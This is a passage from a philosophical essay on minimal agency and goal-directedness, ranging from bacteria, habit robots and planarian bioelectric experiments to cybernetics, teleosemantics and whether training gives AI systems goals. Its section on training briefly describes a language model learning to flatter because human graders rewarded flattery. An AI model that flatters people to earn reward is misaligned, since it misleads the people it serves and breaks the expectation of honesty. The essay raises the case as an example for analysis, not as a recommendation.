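The bacterium's metabolism powers its ion pumps, the pumps keep its enzymes working, and the enzymes run the metabolism, so the bacterium is a network of the right kind. Sugar belongs to its environment because it affects the cell and the cell uses some of it. Oddly, this wording excludes sunlight, because a bacterium has no effect on the sun. The cell depends on getting sugar fast enough. Its enzymes determine that need, so a species with different enzymes might need something else from the same drop of water. But whether any sugar arrives depends on the water.

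The cell compares the current sugar concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago. When the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so it swims for longer in directions that happen to lead to more sugar. It modulates its interaction with the sugar by changing how often its motors reverse, which changes how much sugar it meets. This modulation is adaptive because the cell uses the extra sugar to rebuild its enzymes, pumps and motors. So the bacterium is an agent in this interaction.

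The bacterium is an agent with a very narrow view of the world. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no access to its own position and registers only one quantity going up and down over time. They describe more complex agents as gaining a richer order in space and time. Honeybees may find their way back to the hive by matching a remembered sequence of views, some animals also use distances, and humans add symbols for space and time. On this view, foresight extends the reach of agency, but agency begins without it.

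The requirement that the modulation be adaptive causes a problem when an action fails. *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals that fit its receptors but that it can't use as food. Doing so does not help maintain the cell, so read literally, the definition implies that the bacterium is not an agent on that occasion. Yet it is natural to say that the bacterium was fooled, and only something that was already acting can be fooled. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) raises the closely related difficulty of telling an adaptive movement that has failed from one that is simply dysfunctional, like a tremor. The obvious fix is to require that such modulations *usually* help. But "usually" has to mean in some set of circumstances, and if those are the circumstances in which the mechanism evolved, the definition now depends on evolutionary history, which was not part of it before.

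The same example raises the question of whether a reflex counts as agency if it serves the organism but operates independently of the rest of it. Barandiaran and colleagues leave this open. They hold that the system as a whole must do the regulating, and the bacterium in their table swims in a way that depends on its metabolism. But in much of *E. coli* chemotaxis, the receptors and motors respond to a rising concentration in about the same way whether or not the cell is short of food. If the requirement is strict, bacterial chemotaxis, the standard example of minimal agency, meets it only sometimes.

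Fred Cummins argued that the verdict on the kitten depends on where the observer draws the boundary, a point Tomczyk takes up. If the mother and her kittens count as one feline family, the source of the movement is inside the system and all three conditions hold. The definition makes this move easy because it is applied to processes one at a time. Each process in the mother depends on and enables others in the mother, and the same is true of the kitten, so the two together pass. The closure account prevents this by requiring that the set of processes cannot be split into two sets that are each closed. A similar requirement here would exclude the family, because the mother could carry on without the kitten. The family would then not be an agent, even if an observer chose to study it as one system.

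### Agency without metabolism

Barandiaran and colleagues deliberately leave chemistry out of their definition. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno had restricted autonomy to metabolism and biological organization, but here the interdependent processes can be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of perception and movement, or social habits. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that life is sufficient for agency, at least where a living thing has to regulate its interactions, but not necessary.

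Later writers often tie agency to life more closely than Barandiaran and colleagues do. Mossio cites their 2009 paper when setting out the biological autonomy view, but describes agency as a capacity of living beings. Tomczyk observes that the paper's three conditions don't mention life, but concludes that Barandiaran and colleagues tend to recognize only living systems as agents. They do use cells as their clearest illustration. But they also say that an agent's norms need not trace back to a living organization, so the absence of a metabolism does not settle whether something is an agent. They exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as one that optimizes a function somebody else has fixed.

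If an agent doesn't need a metabolism, something else has to sustain itself and generate norms, and the main candidate is habit. Barandiaran argues in *Autonomy and Enactivism* (2017) that theorists have too often conflated autonomy with autopoiesis. He proposes a theory of sensorimotor autonomy, the self-maintenance of a network of habits and skills rather than of a body. Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran developed the idea in the book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017).

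On the enactive view, a habit can sustain itself. A typist who learned on one keyboard layout, for example, maintains her skill by using that layout, and having the skill makes her choose it again. Another layout might be just as fast, but on it her fingers keep going to the wrong places, and what makes those places wrong has nothing to do with her metabolism. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* similarly says that a habit "calls" for its exercise, that the exercise makes it more durable, and that people prefer some ways of reaching a goal because they are habitual and comfortable.

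The enactive view would help with the problem that nervous systems posed for the biological autonomy view. Much of what animals do is hard to explain as maintaining a metabolism, and some habits damage the animal's body. If a way of life can sustain itself as a body does, it gives the animal a second source of norms, and the animal's pursuits don't all have to serve its metabolism.

### A robot that forms habits

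A path across a field persists because people prefer to walk where the grass is short, and their walking keeps it short. *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) describes a simulated robot whose behaviour reinforces itself in a similar way.

At any moment the readings of the robot's sensors and motors define a point in an abstract space, with each reading scaled to run from 0 to 1. As the robot moves, the program drops markers in this space, called nodes. A node records where the robot was in the space, how its readings were changing, and a weight that starts at zero. When the robot later comes near a node, the node pushes the motors to change as they changed before, and also draws the robot back toward familiar readings. There is no reward for doing well. The weight *w* of each node simply follows the rule

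d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*d*

where *d* is 1 when the robot's readings match the node exactly and falls quickly toward 0 as they move away. Every node therefore loses one unit of weight per unit of time unless the robot returns to it. With the constants that Egbert and Barandiaran chose, gain and loss balance at a distance of about 0.05, so a node gets stronger only while the robot is very close to repeating what it did before. A fresh node that the robot never revisits loses half its influence in about 440 units of time.

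In one experiment the robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and moved around an arena with a light in the middle. For the first 100 units of time a separate program steered it toward the light, and then the nodes took over. Every 50 units the experimenters moved it to a random place. It kept approaching the light, and robots that had been steered along a wiggling course kept wiggling. Robots trained to avoid the light kept avoiding it. The behaviour lasted longer than the original nodes would have remained effective without reinforcement, so the robot was maintaining the nodes through the behaviour they produced.

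In another experiment, which used no training, Egbert and Barandiaran scattered 5,000 nodes by random walks through the space and repeatedly released the robot from random starting points. It settled into a small number of repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five groups. In one group, the robot circled the light in a square with rounded corners. Later work suggests that the body limits which patterns can last. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) compares robots that see with robots that hear. Habits formed with the same sense were more alike than habits formed with different senses.

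These habits meet part of the 2009 definition quite well. Egbert and Barandiaran stress that a habit includes the behaviour as well as the nodes. The two depend on each other, since the nodes fade if the behaviour stops and the behaviour can't continue without them. But the nodes fade only because a programmer wrote a −1 into the rule, and whether decay inside a simulation makes anything precarious is a separate question.

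Adaptivity is harder to find. In a simpler version, the experimenters trained a robot to move back and forth on one side of a light. When they displaced it, it soon returned to the same movement. This need not be regulation, since a marble pushed up the side of a bowl also returns to the bottom. The pull toward familiar readings follows the same rule whether the habit is flourishing or about to disappear. By Di Paolo's standard, this is toughness, like that of the thick cell wall. His objection to autopoiesis also applies here, because if repetition is the only standard for a habit, nothing can go badly for it until it ends.

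Egbert and Barandiaran say they have not explored the adaptivity of habits in detail. They also leave open whether a single habit could be an agent or whether it would take an ecology of habits that regulate one another. In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) applied the 2009 definition to their model of habits and argued that some structures in it are autonomous individuals that adapt to changes in their environment in ways that help them stay viable.

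This conclusion is strange because it makes the habit, rather than the robot, the agent. Egbert and Barandiaran write of habits as helping or harming their "host". By the same reasoning, a woman's nail-biting might be a small agent with a goal of its own, even if she wants to stop. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason to prefer the ecological version, in which the agent is the person's whole repertoire of skills and habits, and nail-biting is a part that fits badly with the rest. Modellers have begun to move in this direction. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) takes up the criticism that the earlier models were too minimal, and that an artificial agent would need an increasingly complex network of habits. A network that protected its members by adjusting to threats could satisfy the definition, whereas a single habit of the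 2014 kind only resembles something that does.

### Human-machine systems and groups

A definition of agency that includes networks of habits may also include many other things. Tomczyk argues that it covers some groups and some systems made up of a person and a device, even though neither kind is alive as a whole.

The case for counting human-machine systems as agents starts from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis. When a person and a device continuously affect each other in solving a problem, Clark and Chalmers treat them as a single cognitive system. Tomczyk holds that such a system sets its own boundary by coming together for a task, that it is the source of what it does, and that the value it pursues comes from within it. She grants that the human part is responsible for all this, but thinks it doesn't matter where in the system the initiative lies.

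It seems to matter a great deal under the fuller definition. A person who solves equations on a laptop would survive without it, and the laptop needs the person only to charge its battery and occasionally repair it. As with the cat and kitten, one side can carry on alone. A blind person who navigates with a device that turns images into sounds is a better example, because the device helps sustain a set of skills. Even so, all the norms in this example come from a person who already had norms. Even if the pair is an agent, it doesn't follow that the device would have any purpose without the person.

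Groups are more interesting because no single member has to supply the goal. Tomczyk draws on the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass, who argues that groups have causal powers that their members lack individually. People in a queue behave as they do because of a norm that the queue upholds. But a queue is a poor candidate for agency, and Tomczyk concedes that it is hard to credit one with a goal. It does nothing to keep itself going and dissolves when everyone has been served.

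Critics have usually objected that groups don't produce their own parts. John Mingers points out that a social group's members come from biological reproduction, and that they can leave the group or belong to several at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann tried to avoid this difficulty by treating acts of communication, rather than people, as the components of a social system, since communications do give rise to further communications. Mingers answers that Luhmann never explains how communications arise from the people who communicate.

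This is a serious objection to calling a group autopoietic. It has much less force against the 2009 definition, which requires only that a system's processes depend on and enable one another, not that the system produce its components. In a bakery company, sales pay the wages, wages keep the bakers at work, the baking supplies the shops, and each of these activities would soon stop without the others. When bakers leave, the company hires replacements. It needs to stay solvent, and when cash runs low the managers notice and close a shop or raise prices. The company is therefore a network with a limit to its viability, a way of detecting drift toward that limit, and a response that helps keep the network going. It fits the definition rather better than the robot's habits do.

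A defender of the definition could object that a company's identity isn't its own, because founders and a legal system created the company. But some criminal gangs are organized in much the same way without any charter, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept that an agent's identity can develop with the help of other agents. They mention social organization as one of the scales at which autonomy might appear, though they don't develop an account of collective agency.

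The more natural response is to accept that companies meet the enactive definition. People often say that a company is trying to survive, and they may be right. It is much less clear that bankruptcy is bad for the company itself, apart from its effects on the staff, owners and customers. If bankruptcy isn't bad for the company, then a system can maintain itself and meet the definition without having a stake in what happens. If it is, then a system can have a stake without a metabolism or a body of its own, and a machine with the right organization could have one too.

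## Goals before life: Levin and basal cognition

If a company can have a stake in what happens without having a metabolism, perhaps a system can have a goal without sustaining itself at all. Michael Levin thinks it can. People often group him with the metabolism-first schools, and he shares a good deal with them. He treats single cells as agents and holds that a self constructs its own boundary, which can grow or shrink during its lifetime. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) gives the example of an early embryo, which can develop into two normal bodies if an experimenter cuts it in half, so nothing about the individual cells determines how many animals they will form.

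Levin disagrees with those schools about what a goal requires. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he treats a homeostatic circuit as the simplest thing with a goal. Such a circuit measures some quantity, compares it with a stored setpoint and acts to reduce the difference. He calls these circuits an ideal candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, and considers them independent of material and scale. They need not make their own parts or be harmed if they fail. On this view, a thermostat has a goal, although a very small one.

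Levin attributes goals to such simple systems because human goals developed gradually, both in the species and in each person, who begins as a single egg cell. He infers that our goals must have developed from primitive goals, and that no line separates real goals from "just physics". The premise is true, but the inference is weaker than it looks, because goals could have developed from something that wasn't a goal. For example, two of the small bones in a mammal's middle ear evolved from jaw bones, but chewing is not a primitive kind of hearing.

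Levin also points out that engineers can combine living tissue and machinery in any proportion, and asks how many living cells a robot would need before their cognition spread to the whole. Nobody can give a number, but a distinction can be real without having a sharp boundary. Some men are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. A defender of the metabolic view could add that the relevant measure is how far the hybrid as a whole maintains itself, rather than how much of it is living tissue.

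Levin's account was closer to biology in 2019. He already used "goal" in the engineer's sense, but he traced higher goals to the drive of living things to reduce stress, which he defined as the gap between current conditions and the best conditions for life. By 2022 he described stress as a response to distance from a setpoint, whether or not that setpoint was related to survival.

An interviewer for Thought Economics suggested to Levin that cognition came first and that life arose as a way of scaling it up. Levin did not dispute this, and said that he had no interest in defining life. As a historical claim, it needs evidence that chemical systems pursued goals before cells existed. Levin cites gene networks that can learn associations, but that work used computer models of networks that evolved inside cells. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*,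 describe research on learning in simpler chemical networks as still under way. The claim that goals don't require life is easier to defend, because a single nonliving thing with a goal would establish it, even a thermostat if it really had one.

### The cognitive light cone

Levin proposed the cognitive light cone as a way to compare agents as different as bacteria and people. It is the extent in space and time of the largest goals an agent can pursue. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that light could connect to it. The cognitive light cone doesn't measure how far an agent can see, since a person can see a star without having any goal that concerns it.

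A bacterium pursues goals such as a better supply of sugar. According to Pezzulo and Levin, a single cell's goals extend over microns, and its memory and anticipation over minutes. The cells in the stump of a salamander's leg work toward a complete limb, which is roughly a thousand times as wide as a cell and takes weeks to regrow. They can regrow the correct limb from a cut at any point along it, and they stop when it is complete. A person can work to stabilize world food prices over the coming century, a goal that covers the planet and extends beyond that person's death.

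Other animals fall in between. Levin's example is a rat, which has some memory and can plan a little, but cannot care about what will happen in the next town two months from now. The dimensions don't always grow together. A honeybee, for example, navigates over a large area but probably does not plan far ahead.

The light cone is a sensible way to compare goals by size, with foresight as one way for a goal to get bigger. But it can't show whether a goal is the system's own. A computer that steers a space probe to Pluto works toward a state billions of kilometres and several years away, far beyond a rat's reach, but engineers chose the destination.

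### How cells join into a body

Levin's account of how small goals become large ones relies on electricity. Nearly all cells maintain a voltage across their membranes, using ion pumps and channels that let particular ions through. Neighbouring cells can share their electrical state through gap junctions, which are protein channels that directly connect their interiors. Nerve cells use the same kind of machinery, but their signals change within milliseconds, while the voltages that guide growth change over minutes or hours.

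According to Levin, connecting cells in this way enlarges every part of the homeostatic circuit. The group can measure conditions across a region and act on a larger scale because many cells grow or move together. Its setpoint can also be much more complex. A single cell can hold its own voltage steady, whereas a network can hold a pattern of voltages across a tissue and restore it after a disturbance. Levin thinks these patterns store the shape the body is supposed to have.

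Gap junctions also blur the boundary between one cell and the next. A hormone binds to a receptor on a cell's surface, so the cell can respond to it differently from a signal of its own. But when an injury causes a surge of calcium in one cell, the calcium can flow through a gap junction into a neighbouring cell. Nothing about the calcium marks where it came from, so the neighbour reacts as if it had been injured itself. Levin argues that this makes it hard for cells to exploit one another, because any harm a cell does to its neighbour quickly affects the first cell too.

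Levin interprets cancer as the reverse process. When a cell loses its electrical connection to the rest of the body, its goals shrink to those of a single cell, and it multiplies and migrates as if the body were just its surroundings. In tadpoles, cells with a cancer-causing gene had abnormal voltages and formed tumours. When experimenters also gave the cells an ion channel that corrected the voltage, the tissue could develop normally even though the cancer gene's product was still abundant.

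This is good evidence that voltage helps to control growth, but it doesn't show that a tumour cell has a goal. Levin says that scientists can investigate these mechanisms without accepting his wider claims about minds. That makes the research program more robust, but it also means that success in the laboratory does little to confirm those claims.

### Worms with two heads

The best-known experiments use planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. For *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut off the heads and tails of nearly 600 genetically identical worms and put the trunks in octanol, a drug that interrupts the worms' electrical network by blocking gap junctions. They left the trunks there for the first three days of regrowth, then moved them to plain spring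 water, and counted each worm's heads on day 21.

About 25% of the trunks had grown a head at each end and 72% looked normal. The rest had no eyes and no clear shape. The researchers then cut the worms again, this time without the drug, which washes out of the tissue within a day. All 100 recut two-headed worms grew two heads again.

When the team recut 155 of the normal-looking worms in plain water, 23% grew two heads, almost the same proportion as in the first round. The researchers had assumed that these worms had escaped the drug's effect, in which case each should have grown back with one head. The worms matched untreated ones in their tissues, the activity of important genes and the distribution of their stem cells. They differed in the pattern of voltage across the body, although the dye that showed this reached only the outermost layers of cells. A drug that changes the voltage could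 also return two-headed worms to growing one head.

So the worms stored something that their current anatomy did not reveal and that affected how they would regrow after a future injury. Results with other drugs make it more likely that voltage is responsible. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a treatment that reduces the voltage across cell membranes by opening chloride channels also produces two-headed worms, while one that increases the voltage produces headless worms.

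Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2015), in *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, got a different result with another species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, which has a pointed head. They treated more than 243 tail-end fragments with octanol for three days, then left them in water for a week to finish regrowing. Some grew rounded or triangular heads like those of other planarian species, and their brains changed shape too. A closely related chemical that doesn't block gap junctions had no effect. Within 30 days the worms had remodelled their heads back to their own species' normal shape, without further injury.

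Levin's theory explains this second result fairly well, since a system with an intact setpoint should correct an error caused by a temporary disturbance. On this account, the drug changed the setpoint itself in the two-headed worms. The weakness is that researchers could tell which of these had happened only after seeing what the worms did. A theory that predicted which species would recover would be much more impressive.

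Both experiments also fail to help settle the dispute about metabolism, because every worm in them was alive. Two heads don't obviously help a worm survive, but like the spawning salmon, this is a problem only for the view that every purpose must promote survival.

### What Levin says about AI

Pezzulo and Levin identify five principles behind biological intelligence and contrast each with current AI. Their practical aim is to understand why engineers have not built machines as flexible as organisms. Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that hopes to develop AI inspired by biology. The last column of the table separates what bears on having goals from what bears on performance.

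| Principle | In organisms | In most current AI | What the contrast bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | They set goals, learn by acting and keep themselves in existence | Designers supply most of the data, tasks and rewards | Where goals come from |
| Self-assembly | They grow from cells that already solve problems of their own | A central program controls passive hardware | Robustness and the growth of new abilities |
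| Rebuilding | They replace their parts and reconstruct their memories as they go | Designers fix the architecture and the measure of error, and new learning can erase old skills | Mostly robustness |
| Use of physical constraints | Their bodies and limited energy simplify the control of behaviour | Few mainstream systems build physical limits into their design | Efficiency and reliability |
| Signalling | Goals of the whole body guide the parts, which keep some independence | Connections and learning rules are mostly fixed in advance | Coordination |

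Most of these are contrasts in capability. A system that forgets how to play chess when it learns to drive is fragile, but it may still have been trying to win at chess. A thermostat with spare parts would be more robust than an ordinary one, but its goal would be no more its own. The contrasts may not last, either. Pezzulo and Levin say that self-play, active learning and more autonomous software around AI models are already changing what AI systems can do.

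The contrast in autonomy does concern where goals come from. Pezzulo and Levin say that existing forms of active learning are not connected to the needs of a system that maintains itself, and they list autopoiesis among the milestones for future machines. Their position resembles the metabolism-first view, but they recommend self-maintenance as a route to better machines, not as a condition for having a goal. They write that sustaining oneself is a precondition for everything else in organisms, though "not necessarily in artificial systems". They count something as simple as a setpoint as a goal, and by that standard many AI systems already have goals.

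Levin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligences*, broadens the question from today's AI to the variety of bodies and minds he expects people to create. He argues that debates about intelligent machines raise questions that biological beings also face, and leave out basic facts of developmental biology. In an essay excerpted by Bownds (2024), in *The Fear of Diverse Intelligences Like AI*, he asks why natural evolution should have a permanent monopoly on producing systems with preferences and goals. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks goals require an evolutionary past, but it has less force against the autonomy theorists, who require self-maintenance and don't rule out a machine that maintains itself.

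Levin told Thought Economics that people force language models to talk, and that their output may have little to do with whatever mind they have. He considers this an open scientific question. If he is right, a chatbot's statements about whether it wants anything are poor evidence either way.

### Whose goal is it?

An obvious objection is that anyone who watches a system for long enough can find a state it tends to reach and call that its goal, so the goal may belong to the observer rather than to the system. Levin's claims about sorting algorithms show how easily this could happen. He says that even bubble sort, a short program that puts a list in order by swapping neighbouring items, can show delayed gratification, because it accepts a temporary setback on the way to its goal.

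Bubble sort orders the list 3, 4, 1, 2 by swapping 4 with 1, then 4 with 2, then 3 with 1 and finally 3 with 2. One observer might measure progress by counting how many of the three neighbouring pairs are in the right order. That score starts at 2, drops to 1 after the first swap, and then goes to 2, 2 and 3, so the program seems to accept a loss for the sake of a later gain. Another observer might count how many of all the possible pairs, neighbouring or not, are in the wrong order. That number falls steadily from 4 to 0. The research that Pezzulo and Levin cite used versions of sorting with multiple agents, some of which had to work around defects, so this small example doesn't refute it, but it shows that a striking psychological description of the same behaviour can depend on what the observer counts.

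Levin replies that attributions of goals are testable. He treats them as a variant of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, and judges them by how much prediction and control they give for the effort involved. Someone who wants to change what a mechanical clock does has to alter its mechanism, but can change what a thermostat does by altering the setpoint, without knowing how the heating works. A trainer can change a pigeon's behaviour with rewards while knowing nothing about its neurons. The same test rules out saying that a thermos flask knows whether to keep a drink hot or cold, because thermodynamics already explains everything it does.

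Levin's view is a good answer to the charge that attributing goals is arbitrary. The dial on a thermostat controls the temperature of the room, and describing a thermos differently cannot give it such a control. Levin's view also led his group to look for a stored body plan in planarians, and the two-headed worms are a success for the view.

Levin's account doesn't answer the metabolism-first schools, which ask whether a goal is the system's own. They can agree that a thermostat's setting predicts what it will do and still deny that the goal belongs to the thermostat. Prediction and control can't settle that question, since a goal somebody else chose predicts behaviour just as well as one the system has for itself. Levin also links goals to a functional kind of caring, in which a system responds to its distance from a setpoint. If that is all caring means, thermostats care about temperature,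 and his critics will object that they mean something else by caring.

The worms are a difficulty for Levin's critics. Researchers gave them the tendency to grow two heads, much as an engineer gives a thermostat its setting. Yet when a two-headed worm regrows both heads months later in plain water, it seems odd to say that it is only carrying out the researchers' purpose. So a goal can come from outside and still become a system's own. The metabolism-first schools can explain this by saying that the worm's living body has taken over maintaining the pattern. But they then can't conclude that a machine's goals aren't its own just because people gave it those goals.

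### Lyon and the limits of basal cognition

Levin's work belongs to basal cognition, the study of sensing, memory and goal pursuit in systems without brains. Researchers in this field need not accept that goals come before life. Pamela Lyon, a philosopher of biology who did much to establish the field, has argued since 2006 for a "biogenic" approach, which explains cognition by starting with what organisms need to live. In her account, cognition is what lets an organism become familiar with its surroundings, value some features over others, and respond in ways that serve needs such as survival, growth and reproduction.

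Lyon and Levin, who have written together, agree that a bacterium has cognition even though it has no nervous system, but they disagree about whether a thermostat has any. By Lyon's standard it doesn't, because it isn't an organism and has no needs for its responses to serve. This puts her closer to the autonomy theorists than to Levin on the question that matters for AI, although she and Levin both use the label "basal cognition".

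Evidence about bacteria, plants or flatworms can't settle the disagreement between Levin and those who think agency requires metabolism, because both views predict cognition in these organisms. Levin would need a nonliving system whose behaviour is easier to predict from its own goals than from its mechanism and its makers' aims. Sorting algorithms are his most developed candidate so far, but their goals probably depend too much on the choice of measurement to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with him.

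## Purposes from feedback, selection or interpretation

Levin's homeostatic circuit comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, which began about thirty years before the theory of autopoiesis. The founders of cybernetics already held that a machine could have a purpose without sustaining itself. Later philosophers who agreed looked for the source of purpose either in a history of selection or in how well a system's behavior can be predicted by treating it as having goals.

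### Purpose as error correction

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the field's founding essay to an anti-aircraft device that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build during the Second World War. A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so the device had to predict from tracking data where the plane would be when the shell arrived. With Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, they went on to ask what purposeful behaviour looks like from the outside, whatever the behaving thing is made of. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, sort behaviour by asking:

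- Does the object supply the energy for what it does? A thrown stone does not.
- Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event?
- Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is under way?
- Does the object extrapolate, as a cat does when it runs to where a mouse is going to be?

A clock fails the second test because its hands are not heading for any particular final position, even though people build it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way. A gun can also serve a purpose, but it fires just as well at random. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is different because it uses its aiming error to steer. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that the goal shows in how the machine moves, whoever gave it the goal. The torpedo poses a difficulty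 for the view that purposes serve self-maintenance, because it achieves its goal by destroying itself.

The best argument for this account is that it explains failures. If a target-seeking machine corrects too strongly, it overshoots, corrects even more strongly the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Such a patient has no obvious trouble at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, their hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. The same diagnosis fits the patient and the machine, and making it doesn't require knowing what keeps either of them in existence.

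On this view, foresight requires only more prediction. The cat predicts one path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine.

A thermostat and a bacterium both qualify as purposeful because they correct errors, although the bacterium has no target concentration of sugar. A language-model agent (a language model run in a loop with tools and a task) can be a clearer case than either. If its task is to repair a program, it runs the tests, reads the errors, changes the code and tries again until the tests pass. A single answer the model gives without checking anything is more like a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast for the frog to correct by sight. Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful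 behaviour without feedback, which fits poorly with their remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback.

The account provides no way to say that a system is working badly. Suppose someone mounts a thermostat above a radiator, so that it reads too warm and holds the room at 15 degrees when the dial is set to 20. It still corrects errors reliably, returning the room to 15 each time. To say that the room is too cold, we have to know what the thermostat is supposed to do, and we can't learn that from its behaviour alone.

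### Purpose from a history of selection

According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a part's purpose, or what it is supposed to do, is whatever its predecessors did that explains why more of them came to exist. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps explain why animals still have hearts. A heart too weak to pump still has the purpose of pumping, because it descends from hearts that did.

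Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, gives the example of the male hoverfly, which hovers until something flies past, then darts to intercept it. Biologists found that the male turns by the angle of the target's image from the centre of the fly's retina, minus a tenth of the image's angular speed, plus or minus 180 degrees. An image 60 degrees off centre that moves at 100 degrees per second calls for a turn of 130 degrees. The rule lets the male intercept female hoverflies, which have a standard size and speed, but he also follows it for pebbles and distant birds.

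Millikan says that the fly's goal is to catch females, because the mechanism spread only through the chases that ended with one. His behaviour alone might suggest that the goal is to chase anything that makes the right kind of spot on his retina. On Millikan's view, chasing a bird is a mistake, however often it happens. The bird may well eat him, but that isn't what makes the chase a mistake, because his goal doesn't depend on his own survival. For the same reason, the spawning salmon is not a problem for this view, as it was for the self-maintenance views.

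Animals can also acquire new purposes by learning. A rat that falls ill after eating will afterwards avoid anything with the same taste. If it ate soap, it now has the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has had that purpose before. Millikan adds that such a purpose can be bad for the animal. A rat that caught an infection just after eating corn might learn to avoid corn in a place where it will starve without corn. She also counts cycling as a circus poodle's own biological purpose, since the poodle learned to do it by the methods that helped its ancestors get food.

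Fred Dretske emphasized learning within a single life. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarizes the idea, conditioning connects an inner state to a movement because the state indicates some condition in the world, and indicating that condition then becomes the state's function. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. One of its brain states already occurs when the light is on, and training makes that state cause the paw to press. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) explains Dretske's distinction between the cause that triggers a movement and the cause that set up the connection. The brain state triggers each press, but it is connected to the paw because it occurred with the light in the past.

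On the selection view, a thermostat has a purpose only because people designed it for one. Supporters of this view disagree about bacteria. Some marine bacteria carry tiny magnets that steer them down toward oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a case Dretske considered, in which someone uses a bar magnet to lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria seem to have made a mistake, but they haven't if the magnets' function is only to indicate magnetic north. Dretske came to hold that only learning produces the kind of content that explains behaviour, which rules these bacteria out. Artiga's *Strong Liberal Representationalism* defends the opposite view, that many simple detectors really represent things.

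### Training as a source of an AI system's goals

If learning can give a rat a purpose, perhaps training can give one to a machine. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the connections in a neural network so that rewarded actions become more likely. Suppose one of the network's internal states happens to track an approaching obstacle. If steering by that state earns more reward, training strengthens that state's control over steering. This is very close to the process Dretske described in animals.

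Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether a network is an agent depends on how it was trained. In supervised learning, a network learns to give the right output for each input, such as the right label for a photograph. Networks trained this way meet Dretske's criteria for agency, as do those trained by reinforcement learning, but Butlin counts only the reinforcement learners as agents, because they exploit the effects of their outputs on what they encounter next. Language models usually get both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, where a prediction has no effect on the text that follows. Developers then often reward them for completing tasks with many steps, where an early command changes what the model has to deal with later. On Butlin's distinction, only the second stage could make the model an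 agent. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment are capable of a more demanding form of agency.

A system trained with reward need not have reward as its goal. A chess program, for example, might have the goal of winning, and reward would only be the reason it acquired that goal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list as a dogma the assumption that all goals amount to maximizing a reward signal.

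One objection is that the trainers choose the reward, much as an owner sets a thermostat, so the goal is really theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cautions that a theory that uses selection to explain how minds first arise can't rely on selection by somebody who already has a mind. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) object that humans still prescribe what a Mars rover or a protein-predicting program does. They require an agent's actions and goals to reflect what it has learned as an individual. They conclude that language models are not agents yet, but they also exclude single cells, whose reactions seem to depend on their kind alone. So on their view, metabolism is neither sufficient for agency nor required for it.

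Training often rewards something nobody intended, which weakens the objection from the trainers' intentions. Suppose developers want truthful answers and reward the answers that human graders prefer. If graders like flattery, the model will learn to flatter. Flattery was never the developers' purpose, so the model can't have borrowed it from them. A critic can reply that a car with bad wheel alignment pulls to the left, which nobody intended either, and the car doesn't have a purpose as a result. But the model flatters because flattery earned reward earlier, whereas the car's pull to the left isn't explained by any good result it had before.

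That answer relies on the philosopher Larry Wright's idea that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. This formula turned out to be too broad. If a man grips a live electric pole, the current can stop him from letting go, so his grip persists because it lets the current through, but that is hardly what the grip is for. Wright later required the effect to be a "virtue", which in natural selection means that it is adaptive. But if "virtue" means a benefit to the system, training supplies one only if something is already good or bad for the model, which brings back the dispute about self-maintenance. Millikan and Karen Neander instead require a process of selection. Gradual changes to a single network are not selection in the ordinary sense, since nothing reproduces, but some philosophers would count the strengthening of some connections over others as selection.

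Millikan's account probably helps critics of AI purposes more than Dretske's does. Millikan says that a poodle trained to cycle has that purpose as its own, even though the trainer intended it, but only because the dog has an evolved way of getting its dinner. A network's methods of learning come from engineers rather than from its own evolution, so on Millikan's account its goals may trace back through those engineers to human evolution. On Dretske's account, what the network itself learned could be enough to give it purposes of its own.

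### Purpose as a useful interpretation

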